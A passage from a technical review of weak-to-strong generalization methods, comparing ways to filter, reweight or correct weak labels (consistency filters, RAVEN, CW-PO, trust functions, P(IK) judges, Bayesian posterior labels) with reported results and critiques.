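The sum covers only the answers the weak model gave. Each score multiplies the language-model loss for its question and answer, which is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens.

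If four of five answers agree, the majority answer gets a score of 0.95 and the other 0.05. If the split is three to two, the scores are 0.73 and 0.27.

For two classes, these weighted answers are equivalent to one soft label with one example weight. A three-to-two vote for class 0 would normally give a weak label of 0.4, but the scores turn it into a label of 0.20 with a weight of 0.55. An undecided student at 0.5 then gets a pull of −0.17, compared with −0.10 from the soft label of 0.4 and −0.50 from a single hard label. The method therefore weakens a doubtful label relative to a hard label, but strengthens the majority relative to training on all five answers equally.

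The main drawback is that the weak model has to answer every question N times. The full versions also train the student on more examples than plain fine-tuning does, because every rephrased question counts as a new one. Guo and Yang therefore included versions with the training set cut to the size of the original dataset, which allow a fairer comparison with plain fine-tuning.

The experiments used four pairs of Llama and Mistral models on four datasets. At equal data size, the filter beat plain fine-tuning in 14 of the 16 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Reweighting won 13 and lost three. One of those losses was on the commonsense dataset HellaSwag with Llama2-13B as the student, where reweighting scored 76.7% and plain fine-tuning 81.2%. The filter beat reweighting in all eight comparisons on HellaSwag and a dataset of ethical judgments, but reweighting won all four on the exam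 questions of MMLU.

The filter's largest gains, 8 to 20 points, came on the ethics dataset, where plain fine-tuning left every student 6 to 23 points below its weak model. On the other three datasets, the filter's effect at equal size ranged from −1.2 to +5.5 points. The main comparison includes neither soft labels nor the original confidence loss, so it doesn't show whether repeated questions are worthwhile when the weak model's probabilities are available.

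### Recovering the questions that a filter discards

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also filtered by repeated answers but then tried to recover the discarded questions. In the first stage, the weak model writes ten step-by-step solutions to each math problem. Its confidence is the share of solutions that reach the most common answer:

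confidence = (number of solutions with that answer) / 10.

The student trains only on problems above a chosen threshold. In the second stage, this student answers each discarded problem several times, and Shi and colleagues keep the answers it gives consistently. They then train a fresh copy of the student on both sets together.

The first stage only filters the weak labels. The second uses the student's own answers as training labels, but only on problems where the weak model was unsure.

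The weak models were small chat models from the Llama 3 and DeepSeek families, and the students had 70 and 67 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

| Students and data | Weak model | Plain fine-tuning | First stage | Both stages | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.80 | 75.20 | 80.28 | 81.50 | 80.36 |
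| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.36 | 62.39 | 71.11 | 72.94 | 75.66 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

(The paper's text gives 18.2% for plain fine-tuning of Llama 3 on MATH, but only the 27.2% in its tables matches the reported PGR.)

The gains from filtering are large, but the scores for both stages are the best over several thresholds, and Shi and colleagues describe no validation set for choosing the threshold. The MATH scores also come from only 500 problems, so for DeepSeek, one problem changes PGR by 2.4 percentage points. The second stage also improved the score on a larger test of 5,000 problems, where the best DeepSeek student scored 19.96% after the first stage and 21.30% after both, compared with 20.12% for true labels.

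Some of the first-stage gain does not require strict filtering. With a threshold of 30%, which removes only problems where the weak model's answers are widely scattered, Llama 3 achieved 4.2 of its 5.1-point gain on GSM8K, and DeepSeek achieved its whole gain on MATH. Part of the benefit may come from using the most common of ten answers as the label, which is more reliable than a single answer even without a filter. On MATH, however, Llama 3 gained nothing at the 30% threshold and needed a stricter one.

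Recovered questions also need filtering. On GSM8K, with a first-stage threshold of 60%, Llama 3 scored 80.07%. Adding back discarded questions only when their answers were consistent raised the score to 81.50%, while adding them all back lowered it to 78.84%.

On two-class tasks, Shi and colleagues filtered by the weak model's predicted probability instead of repeated answers, and the gains were much smaller. With Qwen-1.8B as the weak model and Qwen-14B as the student, accuracy on SciQ rose from 88.6% to 89.4% after the first stage and 89.7% after the second. On PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, the best gain for Qwen-7B was only 0.07 points, and the strictest threshold lowered its accuracy by 0.54 points.

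The cost is ten solutions per problem from the weak model, further solutions from the much larger student, and a second full training run.

### Turning several weak models into one label

Different weak models make partly different mistakes, so their disagreement is another sign that a label may be wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, use it to train a student that also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction. For two classes, the student outputs two positive numbers, α₁ and α₀, instead of one probability. Its prediction is

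p = α₁ / (α₁ + α₀),

and the sum α₁ + α₀ measures the evidence. Formally, the two numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible value of the probability. If both are 1, every value is equally likely. If both are large, the distribution concentrates around p.

The loss for a label of class k is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log(α_k / (α₁ + α₀)), plus a penalty for evidence in favor of the other class. Each weak model's loss is the average of the losses for both classes, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to them. The total loss combines these averages using a preset weight for each weak model.

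Disagreement between weak models lowers the student's confidence. Consider one example in isolation, using the standard penalty with a coefficient of 1. If two weak models both give class 1 a probability of 0.05, the student's total evidence settles at 10.6. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, evidence for either class incurs a penalty, and the total falls to its minimum of 2.

However, the loss depends only on the average of the weak labels, so disagreement between weak models affects it only by moving that average toward 0.5. Labels of 0.05 and 0.95 from two confident models that contradict each other have the same effect as two labels of 0.5 from models that are both unsure.

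The full method also includes the original loss's self-target, which turned out to be essential. Unlike a simple weight, the self-target makes the student's own predictions part of the training target. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen-7B on SciQ with labels from five weak models of about a billion parameters each and ran every experiment three times.

| Method | Accuracy without self-target | PGR without self-target | Accuracy with self-target | PGR with self-target |
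|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five losses | 83.2 | 0.641 | 85.3 | 0.754 |
| Bayesian method | 83.1 | 0.627 | 86.6 | 0.828 |

The Bayesian method beat averaging the five ordinary losses only with a self-target. Its lead was then 1.3 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs. The evidence estimate seems to help mainly by changing how the student learns from its own predictions. The pattern was similar on a second task, extracting details such as restaurant names from spoken requests. There, the Bayesian method led by 0.002 without the self-target and 0.027 with it, on an F1 scale from 0 to 1.

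Five weak models also cost five rounds of fine-tuning and labeling.

### Learning which weak model to trust

When the student's data differ from the weak models' training data, some weak models may perform much better than others. Jeon and colleagues tested this with weak models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and students trained on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of alteration, plain fine-tuning left the student less accurate than its weak model.

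Their method, RAVEN, learns one weight θᵢ for each weak model:

loss = CE(Σ θᵢ qᵢ, p), with Σ θᵢ = 1.

The weights are part of the target, so they change the label itself, not how much it counts in the loss. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the student, and both steps reduce the same loss.

No true labels are involved, so it may seem surprising that the weights can identify the better weak models. The explanation is that cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss equals

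Σ θᵢ · CE(qᵢ, p).

For a fixed student, this sum falls as weight moves to the weak model whose labels have the lowest cross-entropy with the student's predictions. RAVEN therefore favors the weak model that agrees most with the student, especially if it is also confident. The student's predictions don't change individual labels, but they indirectly affect how much each weak model's labels count.

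This only works if the student is already better than a poor weak model. An untrained student would favor whichever weak model's labels happened to resemble its first guesses. Jeon and colleagues therefore start with equal weights and train only on examples where all the weak models predict the same class. This phase takes 10%, 20% or 50% of training, depending on the validation loss.

Each component was tested on three image datasets whose test images came from new camera locations, hospitals or years. The scores are averages over the three datasets and ten runs.

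| Method | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One weak model | 46.78 | 1.80% |
| Three weak models, equal weights | 49.76 | 10.39% |
| Equal weights, agreed examples first | 50.51 | 10.67% |
| Learned weights | 51.37 | 14.28% |
| Learned weights, agreed examples first (RAVEN) | 51.97 | 16.09% |

Averaging three weak models accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Learned weights add 1.5 to 1.6 points, and the initial phase adds 0.6 to 0.8. The weak models in this test differed only in their random starting points. With three different architectures, RAVEN beat equal weights by a larger margin, 46.03% to 43.40%, as one would expect if there is more to gain from choosing between them. In most runs, RAVEN gave the largest weight to the weak model that was most accurate on the new data.

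RAVEN also outscored most of the single-model methods in the same tests, including AdaptConf, but it had several weak models to draw on.

Jeon and colleagues found that giving each weak model a separate weight on each example worked less well than giving it a single weight for all examples, even though separate weights seem more precise. They attribute this to difficulties in optimization. The formula suggests another reason, which is that the loss with separate weights is smallest when every example uses the weak label closest to the student's current prediction. The target then mostly reinforces that prediction. A single weight per weak model limits this effect because it has to suit thousands of examples at once.

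### Weighting preference data

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, apply example weights to preference data. They train a small weak model to score both responses to a prompt and weight every pair by the difference between the two scores. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, the weight is

C = 2 · [σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 0.5],

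where σ is the logistic function. Since σ(r⁺ − r⁻) is the weak model's probability that its choice is correct, this is the 2r − 1 from the earlier example. A choice made with 80% confidence gets a weight of 0.6, and one made with 55% confidence gets 0.1.

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO) multiplies the loss for each pair by a confidence weight C. The loss can be any standard preference loss, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with an earlier copy of the same model. If s is the probability that the current student implies for the labeled choice, the DPO loss is the hard-label cross-entropy −log s, and the weighted pull toward that choice is C · (1 − s).

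Weighting hard labels by confidence is closely related to training on soft labels. If the weak model's confidence is c and the student predicts 0.5, a soft label pulls the student by c − 0.5, and the weighted hard label pulls it by the same amount, (2c − 1) · 0.5. The pulls differ when the student's prediction moves away from 0.5. For a weak label of 0.2, the pulls on students A and B are −0.54 and −0.36 with the weighted hard label and −0.70 and −0.40 with the soft one. The weighted hard label pulls a confident student less strongly, but it keeps pushing the student past 0.2 toward full certainty in the weak model's choice.

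Afzali and colleagues trained the weak model on human preferences for 30% of the pairs and used it to label the rest. They trained the students with DPO or one of two related losses, IPO and rDPO. They measured success as the percentage of prompts for which a separate reward model scored the student's response higher after preference training than before. Across two pairs of models, three datasets and three losses, CW-PO beat an earlier unweighted method in 16 of 18 comparisons, by 3.4 percentage points on average.

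This comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the earlier method apparently also used worse labels. It trains the weak model differently, and its labels agreed with human preferences 54.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for those from the weak models in CW-PO. A test of different weight formulas is more informative. The average score was 69.4% with σ(r⁺ − r⁻) alone as the weight, which counts a label half as much as a certain one even when the weak model scores both responses equally. The average was 72.7% with C, which gives such labels no weight.

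Afzali and colleagues also compared CW-PO with filtering, which kept only the 30% or 40% most confident preference pairs, for two pairs of models on three datasets. CW-PO scored higher than the better filter in all six cases, by 0.6 to 10.6 points. However, the total weight wasn't equal, and the filtered students had fewer preference pairs to train on in each of their five passes. All of these scores come from single runs, and the main comparisons don't include DPO with soft labels, which would be the closest competitor.

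The weighting adds almost no computation, because the weak model has to score both responses anyway. The main expense is the human labels for training the weak model. In one experiment, CW-PO scored 70.3% with human labels for 20% of the pairs, slightly more than the 69.7% that DPO reached with human labels for every pair.

### A network that learns to recognize mistakes

*Trust Functions* describes a small network that learns from examples to predict which weak labels are correct, instead of assuming that consistent or confident answers are. The network takes the weak model's last-layer hidden state (the list of numbers from which the model computes its output) at the final token of the answer, and outputs a trust score between 0 and 1. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained the network on a benchmark with known answers and applied it to other benchmarks without using those benchmarks'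 answers. They kept the n labels with the highest scores and trained the student on these with equal weight.

For general-knowledge questions, the network learned from MMLU and then scored labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen correct label had a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. A score unrelated to correctness would have an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 for chess puzzles and 0.83 to 0.84 for math problems.

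The table shows students' average accuracy on the five knowledge datasets. All trained students, including those trained on true labels, had the same number of examples. The weak models were OLMo2-1B, with 43.1% accuracy, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 52.6%.

| Training labels | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| Random weak labels | 69.3 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
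| Weak labels with highest confidence | 69.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Same, with five solved examples in the prompt | 72.0 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| Labels on which two weak models agree | 70.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| Trust function | 73.7 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 |

For OLMo2-7B, selecting by the weak model's own confidence was no better than selecting at random, while the trust function came within 0.1 points of true labels. Of the eight students in this test, five showed no statistically significant difference between the trust function and true labels, and one did significantly better with the trust function.

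A much simpler change, adding five solved examples to the prompt for the confidence score, also helped a good deal and brought OLMo2-7B to 72.0%. For the Qwen3 students, this method came within 0.6 points of the trust function. Five solved examples are much easier to obtain than a labeled benchmark, so the trust function has a clear advantage mainly for the larger OLMo2 students.

The paper measures how much of the improvement over the untrained student that comes from training on true labels is recovered by each method. PGR uses the weak model as the baseline instead, which gives every method a higher score here because the untrained students already outperform their weak models. For OLMo2-7B, training on random weak labels scores 48% on the paper's measure and 85% on PGR.

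The trust function adds little computation, because the hidden states are available from the pass that produces the labels. But it needs labeled data in the same format as the new task. It worked less well when the researchers applied it across formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Filtering only requires a reliability score r to rank the labels correctly, while weighting by 2r − 1 also requires the value of r to be accurate. On math problems, the trust scores ranked labels fairly well but differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 11 to 14 percentage points on average. Using them directly as weights would carry that error into the loss.

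A filter still needs a threshold. The paper proposes choosing one with a small set of labeled examples from the new task. If a threshold keeps n of these examples and a share e of them have wrong labels, then Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error rate to at most

e + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability 1 − δ. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 5.5 points, so the observed error rate must be below 4.5% to guarantee less than 10%. In one experiment with a 10% limit, this rule kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and their actual error rate was below the limit. The guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, though, and is weaker if one tries many and picks the best.

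### Confident errors

Asking a weak model the same question repeatedly measures how consistent its answers are, but a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that always adds two percentages when it should multiply them will give the same wrong answer ten times. Consistency filters keep such labels while removing less consistent mistakes, so these labels make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

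Using several weak models helps only if they make different mistakes. The five models that Cui and colleagues tested seem to share many of theirs. Any two gave the same answer on about 75% of the SciQ test items, and the researchers concluded that the models complement each other well. But the models were right about 71% of the time, so two models with independent mistakes would agree on only about 59% of the items. At 75% agreement, both are right on about 58.5% of the items and both are wrong on about 16.5%. Keeping only the labels on which two models agree would therefore raise accuracy from 71% to 78%, compared with 86% if their mistakes were independent.

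The same problem affects the start of RAVEN's training. The examples on which all weak models agree include their shared mistakes, and the student learns these mistakes before it can influence the weights.

A trust function can in principle detect a confident error, because it learns from correct answers rather than from the weak model's certainty. The results for OLMo2-7B support this, but the function doesn't remove all such errors. On the competition problems of Omni-MATH, only 69% of the labels it selected were correct, although students trained on them came within 0.8 to 1.0 points of students trained on true labels.

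Some apparent errors are correct answers. A chess engine checked selected moves that differed from the official solution and found that 66.1% of them led to a forced checkmate and many were stronger than the official move.

### Correct labels lost with the hard examples

The opposite failure is to discard a correct label because the weak model was unsure of it. This happens mostly on hard questions, where a strong student may have the most to learn. Shi and colleagues measured this on MATH, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The average level was 3.48 before filtering and 2.66 among the problems on which all ten answers agreed. The share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

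Very strict filters also lowered accuracy. Llama 3 scored 34.4% on MATH with a threshold of 70% but 22.6% when all ten answers had to agree, below the weak model's 23.8%. For DeepSeek, accuracy was 21.2% with a threshold of 30% and 12.0% with a threshold of 90%. The best threshold depends heavily on the weak model, and a value that works for one can lower accuracy for another.

These results don't prove that the missing hard problems caused the decline, because a stricter filter also leaves fewer problems of every kind. *Trust Functions* separates the two effects better by keeping the number of examples fixed. In its chess experiments, the selected puzzles were easier than average, yet Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% after training on them, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of random puzzles with the official solutions.

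Easy puzzles may simply be better training material, which would explain the gain. A control experiment tested this with random weak labels that had the same mix of difficulty as the trust function's selection. For Qwen3-1.7B, this raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the trust function's 25.4%. For Qwen3-14B, it lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%. Easier puzzles therefore helped the small student but not the large one, whose gain must have come from something else in the selection, such as more accurate labels.

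Losing hard examples thus seems to matter less when plenty of reliable labels remain. The chess dataset was large enough to fill the training set with easy puzzles, while Shi and colleagues started with only 6,000 MATH problems. With a small dataset, a mild filter or a low but nonzero weight is safer.

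## Letting the student's evidence replace or correct the weak label

A score based only on the weak label can reduce a wrong label's influence but can't supply the right one. A strong student could often predict the right label itself, so several methods use its prediction on each example to drop the weak label, replace it or calculate a better one. It is difficult to tell when the student's prediction is correct, because the student can also be confident when it is wrong.

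### Skipping examples on which the student is sure

EleutherAI's confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy restricted to examples on which the student is still unsure. An example counts only if

|p − 0.5| ≤ t,

where t is the median confidence of the weak labels, measured by the same distance from 0.5.

Suppose t is 0.3 and the weak label is 0.2. The sure student A (p = 0.9) lies outside the window, so the label has no effect on it. The unsure student B (p = 0.6) lies inside and gets the same pull as in plain fine-tuning, −0.4. AdaptConf's formula did not separate the two students this way with either sign.

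However, the window only sets A's weight to 0. It doesn't replace the weak label with another target, so training on other examples can still lower A's prediction. If the prediction falls to 0.8, A re-enters the window and the weak label pulls on the prediction with a force of −0.6.

The loss also assumes that the student's confident predictions are right. If the student is confident in a wrong answer, a correct weak label can't correct it. Some of the student's confidence also comes from the weak labels. If a student starts near 0.5 on every example, every example falls inside the window, so the student first becomes confident through plain fine-tuning. If it has by then generalized one of the weak model's mistakes to an example that the weak model labels correctly, the loss discards the correct label. In EleutherAI's tests, the loss was not convincingly better than plain fine-tuning.

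### Training a judge of what the student knows

In Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization, Lang and colleagues replaced the student's raw confidence with the output of a trained classifier. The classifier estimates P(IK), "the probability that I know", which is how likely the student is to answer a question correctly.

To train the judge, the researchers need a second dataset with true labels, and they mainly use ARC, a set of school science questions. The student answers each question after seeing four solved examples, which ensure that its answers have the right format. The researchers compare each answer with the true label and mark the question as known or unknown. They then add a linear layer with two outputs to the student and fine-tune the whole model to predict the mark from the question.

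On the new task, the judge divides each batch at a threshold of 0.8. If P(IK) is above it, the student trains on its own answer. If P(IK) is below it, the student trains on a slightly smoothed version of the weak label. In the general formula for these losses, the mixing weight is therefore

a = 1 if P(IK) > 0.8, and a = 0 otherwise.

If the judge scores A above the threshold and B below it, A's target becomes 1 and its pull becomes +0.1, while B's target stays close to the weak label. Unlike AdaptConf's mixing weight, this one can range from ignoring the student to ignoring the weak label. P(IK) is also separate from p, so the judge can give a low score even when the student gives an answer a probability of 0.9.

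The smoothing uses labels from the rest of the batch. Lang and colleagues connect each example to all the others in a graph and weight the connections by the similarity of the student's final-layer representations. The new label is

smoothed label = 0.9 · weak label + 0.1 · Σ aⱼ lⱼ.

Here lⱼ is the label of example j, which is the student's own answer if the judge accepted it and the weak label otherwise. The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar examples:

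aⱼ = exp(z · zⱼ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(z · zₖ / 0.1),

where z is the representation of the example itself.

This can change a label only slightly. Even if every neighbor has a label of 1, a weak label of 0.2 rises to 0.28. Only labels between 0.44 and 0.56 can cross 0.5. The sum as printed also includes the example itself, which further reduces the neighbors' influence.

The student and the judge train together with the loss

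L = L_gen + λ · L_ik, with λ = 1.

The first term is the cross-entropy with the selected labels on the new task. The second trains the judge on the dataset with true labels. Both terms update the same pretrained model, so the student learns from true labels from another task throughout training.

### How much the selection itself contributes

Lang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, with Qwen-1.8B as the weak model and Qwen-14B as the student. The table gives accuracy in percent on SciQ and two reading-comprehension datasets, BoolQ and CosmosQA.

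| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Smoothing without a judge | 89.86 | 82.28 | 81.36 |
| Judge trained but not used to select labels | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| Selection by the judge, no smoothing | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
| Full method | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |

Removing the judge hurts performance more than removing the smoothing, and Lang and colleagues conclude that knowing what the student knows is the most important part. But the third row suggests that much of the gain comes from training the student on the judge's task. In that version, the student learns the task alongside the weak labels, but the judge's scores don't affect the labels. This version achieves 75% of the full method's improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA.

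Using the scores to select labels adds only 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85 points to that version, before smoothing. The tables don't include standard deviations, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. The extra task with true labels seems to help the student directly, perhaps because judging science answers is good practice for judging other answers. The six losses that the full method outperformed in the main comparison were used without this extra task, so part of the full method's lead may come from the additional data.

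The choice of extra dataset mattered less. Training the judge on CosmosQA instead of ARC gave 90.70% on SciQ and 83.20% on BoolQ. Training it on Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, gave 89.80% on SciQ and 82.99% on BoolQ.

### What the threshold leaves out

The method used the same threshold of 0.8 for both weak models, although GPT-2 was right on only 64.7% of SciQ items and Qwen-1.8B on 83.8%. If P(IK) is well calibrated, an answer scoring 0.75 is probably more reliable than GPT-2's label, yet the method uses the label, and an answer scoring 0.81 may be slightly less reliable than the Qwen-1.8B label it replaces. Ideally, the cutoff would depend on how reliable the weak label is.

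The method also makes no use of very low scores. In one of the paper's examples, the student has to say whether "acid snow" correctly answers the question of what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain, and the judge gives the student's verdict a score of 13.4%. If such scores are calibrated, the method discards useful evidence by returning to the weak label, because in a two-class task the opposite verdict would be right about 87% of the time.

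### Whether the judge works on a new task

The judge is only useful if what it learns from one dataset applies to another. Lang and colleagues tested this by training the judge on ARC and measuring how well its scores separated questions the student could answer from those it couldn't. The table shows the area under the ROC curve in percent, where 50 is chance.

| Test questions | Judge trained on the same dataset | Judge trained on ARC |
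|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.14 | 89.34 |
| BoolQ | 85.08 | 79.02 |
| CosmosQA | 88.01 | 79.92 |
| Winogrande | 73.43 | 63.55 |
| GSM8K | 69.27 | 47.73 |

Lang and colleagues describe the transfer as decent, which is fair for the first three datasets. But on GSM8K's math problems, the judge trained on ARC did slightly worse than chance, so using its scores to select the student's answers would be no better than selecting them at random.

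Other work on predicting a model's correctness has found a similar limit. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its hidden states after it had read the question but before it answered. Classifiers trained on trivia also predicted correctness on other knowledge datasets, for three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that such classifiers do not consistently transfer between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematical reasoning.

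The evidence is more favorable for examples on which models disagree, where a judge matters most. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared classifiers that use a model's own hidden states with classifiers that use another model's. On questions where the models disagreed, the classifiers using the model's own states were consistently better at predicting whether it was right. This supports building the judge from the student itself, provided that true labels from a similar task are available. The networks in *Trust Functions* also need such labels, but they use the weak model's states and can only accept or reject its labels.

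### Combining both answers with Bayes' rule

The AI agents that Wen and colleagues tested at Anthropic developed a method that combines the student's answer with the weak label instead of choosing between them. It treats the untrained student's prediction as a prior, the probability of each class before the weak label is known. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each class after taking the label into account, and the student trains on it as a soft label.

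Suppose that the prior for class 1 is 0.9, the weak label says class 0, and the weak model is right 70% of the time in each class. If the true class is 1, a weak label of 0 is a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If the true class is 0, the label is correct, which happens 70% of the time. The posterior for class 1 is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.794.

The student's answer stands, though with less confidence. If the weak model is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives

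(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 = 0.321.

The weak label now overrides the student's prediction, although neither has changed. The next table adds student B, with a prior of 0.6.

| Accuracy of the weak model | Posterior for A, prior 0.9 | Posterior for B, prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.794 | 0.391 |
| 80% | 0.692 | 0.273 |
| 95% | 0.321 | 0.073 |

When the student and the weak model disagree, the posterior favors the student's answer if the student's prior for it is higher than the weak model's accuracy, and the weak label if it is lower. If the weak model is 70% or 80% accurate, the posterior therefore favors the student's answer on A and the weak label on B. At 95% accuracy, it favors the weak label on both.

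AdaptConf has no term for the weak model's accuracy. With a hard weak label of 0, A's initial target is 0.10 under the printed formula and 0.90 with the sign reversed, whether the weak model is right 70% or 95% of the time.

The product loss is closer to the posterior. If the classes are balanced and the weak model expresses its 70% reliability as a soft label of 0.3, the normalized product of 0.9 and 0.3 is also 0.794. But the product loss counts the same label again at every step. The posterior method instead computes each target from a frozen copy of the student and keeps it fixed for a whole training run. It also estimates the weak model's error rates separately, which can correct overconfident labels.

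These error rates can differ between the classes. Suppose the weak model labels 80% of the true 1s and 40% of the true 0s as 1. If the classes are balanced, it is right 70% of the time, but a label of 0 is stronger evidence than a label of 1. A label of 0 triples the odds of class 0, while a label of 1 only doubles the odds of class 1.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

Estimating a labeler's error rates from a model's predictions predates weak-to-strong learning. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) did this for crowd workers who each label many examples, even when every example has only one label. They first train a model on the raw labels, then treat its predictions as true and count how often each worker gives each label to examples of each class. They then retrain the model on posterior labels calculated from these estimates.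 The method can distinguish careful workers from those who answer at random because careful workers agree with the model more often.

This version would do little with a single weak model. Khetan and colleagues assume that a worker's error rates are the same for every example, and their prior is the overall frequency of each class rather than the student's prediction for that example. With balanced classes and a weak model that is right 70% of the time, every label of 0 becomes a soft label of 0.3, for both A and B, so no label flips.

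The agents' method lets both the prior and the error rates vary between examples. It works in the following steps.

1. The frozen student compares the two candidate responses, once for each combination of prompt wording and response order. Three wordings and two orders give six margins, each the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. These margins determine the prior.
2. For each example, the method records four features: the weak label's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the student and the weak label agree.
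3. Two logistic functions of these features give the probability that the weak label is 1 if the true class is 1, and if the true class is 0. The method chooses their coefficients to make the observed weak labels as likely as possible.
4. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the prior. A temperature then sharpens confident posteriors and softens uncertain ones.
5. The student trains on the posteriors. The method re-estimates the error rates with the trained student's predictions, recalculates the posteriors and repeats the cycle once more.

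Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between estimating hidden labels and fitting a model to them. *Model the Annotation, Not the Noise* (2026) uses a similar combination of steps for image classifiers trained on faulty labels. In that paper, the chance of an error depends on how poorly an image matches its class name, and a wrong label is more likely to name a class similar to the correct one.

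The third step works without true labels because the weak model's accuracy affects how often it agrees with the student. In a group of examples with a prior of 0.9 for class 1, 66% of the weak model's labels should be 1 if it is right 70% of the time, and 86% should be 1 if it is right 95% of the time. The observed share of 1s therefore reveals the accuracy, as long as the prior is correct and the two models make independent mistakes.

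An overconfident student biases the posterior toward its own answers, both because its prior is too high and because the high prior lowers the estimate of the weak model's accuracy. Suppose the student's prior is 0.9 for a group of examples but only 80% of its answers are right, while the weak model is right 70% of the time. The two models then agree on 62% of the examples. Using the 0.9 prior, the method infers an accuracy of 65% for the weak model and calculates a posterior of 0.83 for the student's answer whenever they disagree. The student is actually right in only 63% of these disagreements.

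Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on disagreements. Suppose the student is right on 90 of 100 examples and the weak model on 70, and the weak model's 30 mistakes include all ten of the student's. They agree on 80 examples, so the method estimates the weak model's accuracy at 87.5%. When the two disagree, it then gives the student's answer a posterior of only 0.56, although the student is right every time. When they agree, it gives their shared answer a posterior of 0.98, but that answer is right only 87.5% of the time.

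(Both calculations assume equal error rates in the two classes and leave out the features. The features may help, but one of them creates a problem of its own. Whether the weak label agrees with the student is only known once the label is known, so it should not be used to predict that label. The result is then no longer a strict application of Bayes' rule.)

Re-estimation can also count the weak label more than once, as the product loss does. The pseudocode describes the trained student as a better prior than the frozen one, but the trained student has already learned from the label. If student A fitted its target of 0.794 exactly and this became the new prior, the second target would be 0.62, with weak-label accuracy still at 70%. A third would be 0.41, which favors the weak label. The method limits this by stopping after two training runs, but predicting each label with a student that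 did not train on it would avoid the problem more reliably.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) identifies a more general limit. It concludes that when both the student's existing knowledge and the weak labels are biased, mixing the two generally can't produce an estimator that approaches the truth as the data grow. The posterior method weighs these two sources of evidence well if their reliability is known, but it has no third source to check them against.

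### Other recipes from the same study

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak model and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test data also included two datasets the student had not trained on, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and cost about $18,000. Each started from a different research direction and could share findings and code with the others.

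The table compares some of their recipes with the best of the hand-tuned earlier methods.

| Method | Evidence from the student | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement-weighted resampling, with further steps | Hidden-state probe | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Answers to several prompts | 0.78 |
| Selection by fit with the student's representations | Embeddings | 0.75 |
| Confident weak labels first, then all | None | 0.68 |
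| Adaptive label smoothing | Predictions and change in loss | 0.62 |
| Best hand-tuned method | | 0.23 |

Agreement-weighted resampling starts by fitting a probe to find a direction in the student's hidden states that separates better responses from worse ones. The probe needs no labels, because its answer should reverse when the two responses swap places. The probe doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most weak labels. If the probe and a weak label agree, the example's weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is a small fraction of the lower one. The method then draws a new training set according to these weights, which removes most disagreements, including those in which the student is right.

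The PGR of 0.93 reflects other steps as well as these weights. After one pass over the resampled data, the method randomly changes the student's trainable parameters and moves them toward the changes that make the student's predictions more confident and more consistent when the responses swap places. It also combines 16 students trained with different random seeds.

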